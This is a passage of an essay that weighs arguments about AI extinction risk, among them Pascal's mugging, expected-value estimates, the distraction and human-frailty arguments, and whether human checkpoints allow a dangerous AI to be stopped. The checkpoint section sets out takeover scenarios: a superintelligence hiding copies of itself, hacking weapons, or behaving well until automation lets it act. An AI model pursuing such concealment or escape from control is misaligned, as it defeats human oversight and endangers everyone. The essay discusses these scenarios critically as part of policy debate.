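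Alexander also overreaches when he says that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50 per cent. By that rule, someone who knows nothing about AI should give a 50 per cent chance to extinction in the 2040s, the same to extinction in the 2050s and the same again to the 2060s, which adds up to 150 per cent. This is the same trick as the list of aliens, used in the opposite direction. His own estimate at the time was 33 per cent, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot.

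### When does a risk become a mugging?

If a large enough disaster deserves attention however improbable it is, anyone can control us by describing one. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a hundred trillion happy days of life in return. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the mugger will keep his promise, the offer is worth a hundred happy days on average. Pascal apparently ought to hand over the wallet, and if he hesitates, the mugger can promise more days.

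The Noema essay on AI's existential risk makes a similar complaint about Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of hell makes it rational to believe in God. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, which ends all discussion of priorities. The essay's authors think most AI researchers reject this reasoning about AI, because otherwise those researchers would want to stop all AI research now.

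*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". It compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who feared for the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Those engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch. The comparison is fair within limits, but a mugger can claim a high probability too. It is more telling that even the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study gave a median probability of 0.12 per cent.

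The Noema essay likens AI extinction to an asteroid strike, a known danger on which we spend relatively little because it is so improbable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large impact. The sceptics' median estimate of the AI risk is more than 15,000 times as high over the same period. Even for the smaller asteroid risk, NASA spent more than $300 million on a mission that changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022.

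No exact probability separates a Pascal's mugging from a risk worth taking seriously. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But the chance of dying on one short car journey is far smaller than that, and seat belts are still worth wearing because the risk adds up over many journeys.

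A more useful test is to count only people alive today and see whether the case for acting still holds. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, the lives of 8 billion people are worth about $80 quadrillion, and a billion-dollar programme that removed the whole risk of extinction would be worth its cost if the risk were at least one in 80 million. If the programme removed only a thousandth of the risk, the risk would have to be at least one in 80,000, and the sceptics' median is nearly a hundred times that. This calculation is rough, and nobody knows how to measure what such a programme would achieve. But it doesn't depend on infinite stakes or trillions of future people, and an argument that did would be much closer to the mugger's.

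A mugger also offers no mechanism. Ord and colleagues faced the objection that their formula would rule out even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They replied that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. The argument for AI risk includes a mechanism, so its possibilities don't cancel as neatly, but the dangers AI might prevent still have to be weighed against those it might cause.

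### Distraction and human frailty

A sceptic may have practical reasons for putting the risk aside. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct three that appear often in the press. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger.)

The first premise of the Distraction Argument is that talking about existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies turn the conversation to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today.

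Swoboda and colleagues think the claims about causes are mostly unsupported. They consider ChatGPT's success a simpler explanation for the investment. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased.

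This evidence is suggestive at best, because interest in present harms might have grown faster without the competition. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. The Noema article gives the example of a law against the open release of AI models, which might help keep a dangerous system under control but could also make models less transparent and protect monopolies. The two concerns can therefore conflict over a single law even if attention to one doesn't reduce attention to the other.

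The Noema essay goes too far, though, in claiming that work on existential risk may get in the way of work on known harms but never the reverse. If attention is finite, work on biased hiring software also takes time away from work on extinction. Even a sound Distraction Argument would show only that discussing the risk draws attention away from known harms. Whether that is justified depends partly on how probable the disaster is.

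The Argument from Human Frailty runs as follows:

1. AI can threaten human existence only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, poor judgement or malice.
2. If so, we can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If we can reduce the risk that way, and should do so anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

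Swoboda and colleagues doubt the opening premise. Researchers who work separately, and do nothing foolish individually, might produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the premise can call the lack of coordination a human failing too, but then every accident with any technology comes from human failings, and the premise doesn't help us decide what to do. They also reject the last step, because we may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. That seems right, since telling engineers to be careful doesn't help much if they don't know which failings to guard against.

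### Can we wait for the checkpoints?

The remaining argument is that we will have time to stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.)

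In Swoboda and colleagues' version, a superintelligence can threaten humanity only if people build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down. People can intervene at each of these points, so they can prevent the disaster.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. By definition, a superintelligence plans and persuades far better than people do, so it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. Stopping before anyone builds one is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. AI models have shown new abilities their makers did not expect, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

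In the Noema essay, four AI researchers, including a Google vice president, make a more modest claim. They treat the checkpoints only as "red flags". Until one appears, they would continue some research on the risk but rank it below climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

Their best argument is that AI depends on physical work done by people, who mine the metals, make the chips and build the power stations. A superintelligence that killed us before machines could do all this work would soon stop running, so it would have a reason to keep us alive. They also expect full automation to take a long time, because robotics advances much more slowly than software.

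Swoboda and colleagues don't fully answer this. An AI that made money in financial markets could use it to buy chips only while people were still making them. Swoboda and colleagues also derive much of their conclusion from the definition of superintelligence, but a real system might be excellent at hacking and still be unable to run a mine.

But the physical argument gives an AI a reason to wait, not a reason to spare us. A patient system could behave well while companies automated their mines and factories to save money. The automated economy would then be built through a long series of profitable investments, and people might not recognise any of them as a checkpoint. The argument also does not apply to a person who uses AI to make a pathogen, since that person needs no automated economy.

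One of the essay's own examples also weakens its argument. To show that intelligence isn't what makes one species wipe out another, the authors cite the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, which may have helped cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere. The plants had no hostile aims and weren't competing with most of their victims. The authors say that AI's effect on the climate is up to us, but that is true only if we stay in control.

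The objection about recognising danger and agreeing to stop also applies to the modest version. A red flag is useful only if people see it in time and someone has the power to act on it. That requires tests for dangerous abilities, outside access to unreleased models and laws that let a government halt a project, all in place before the warning comes. The Noema article already supports research into detecting manipulation by AI systems. Its position gives a government good reason to pay for these preparations now and leave the most burdensome restrictions until a checkpoint is near.
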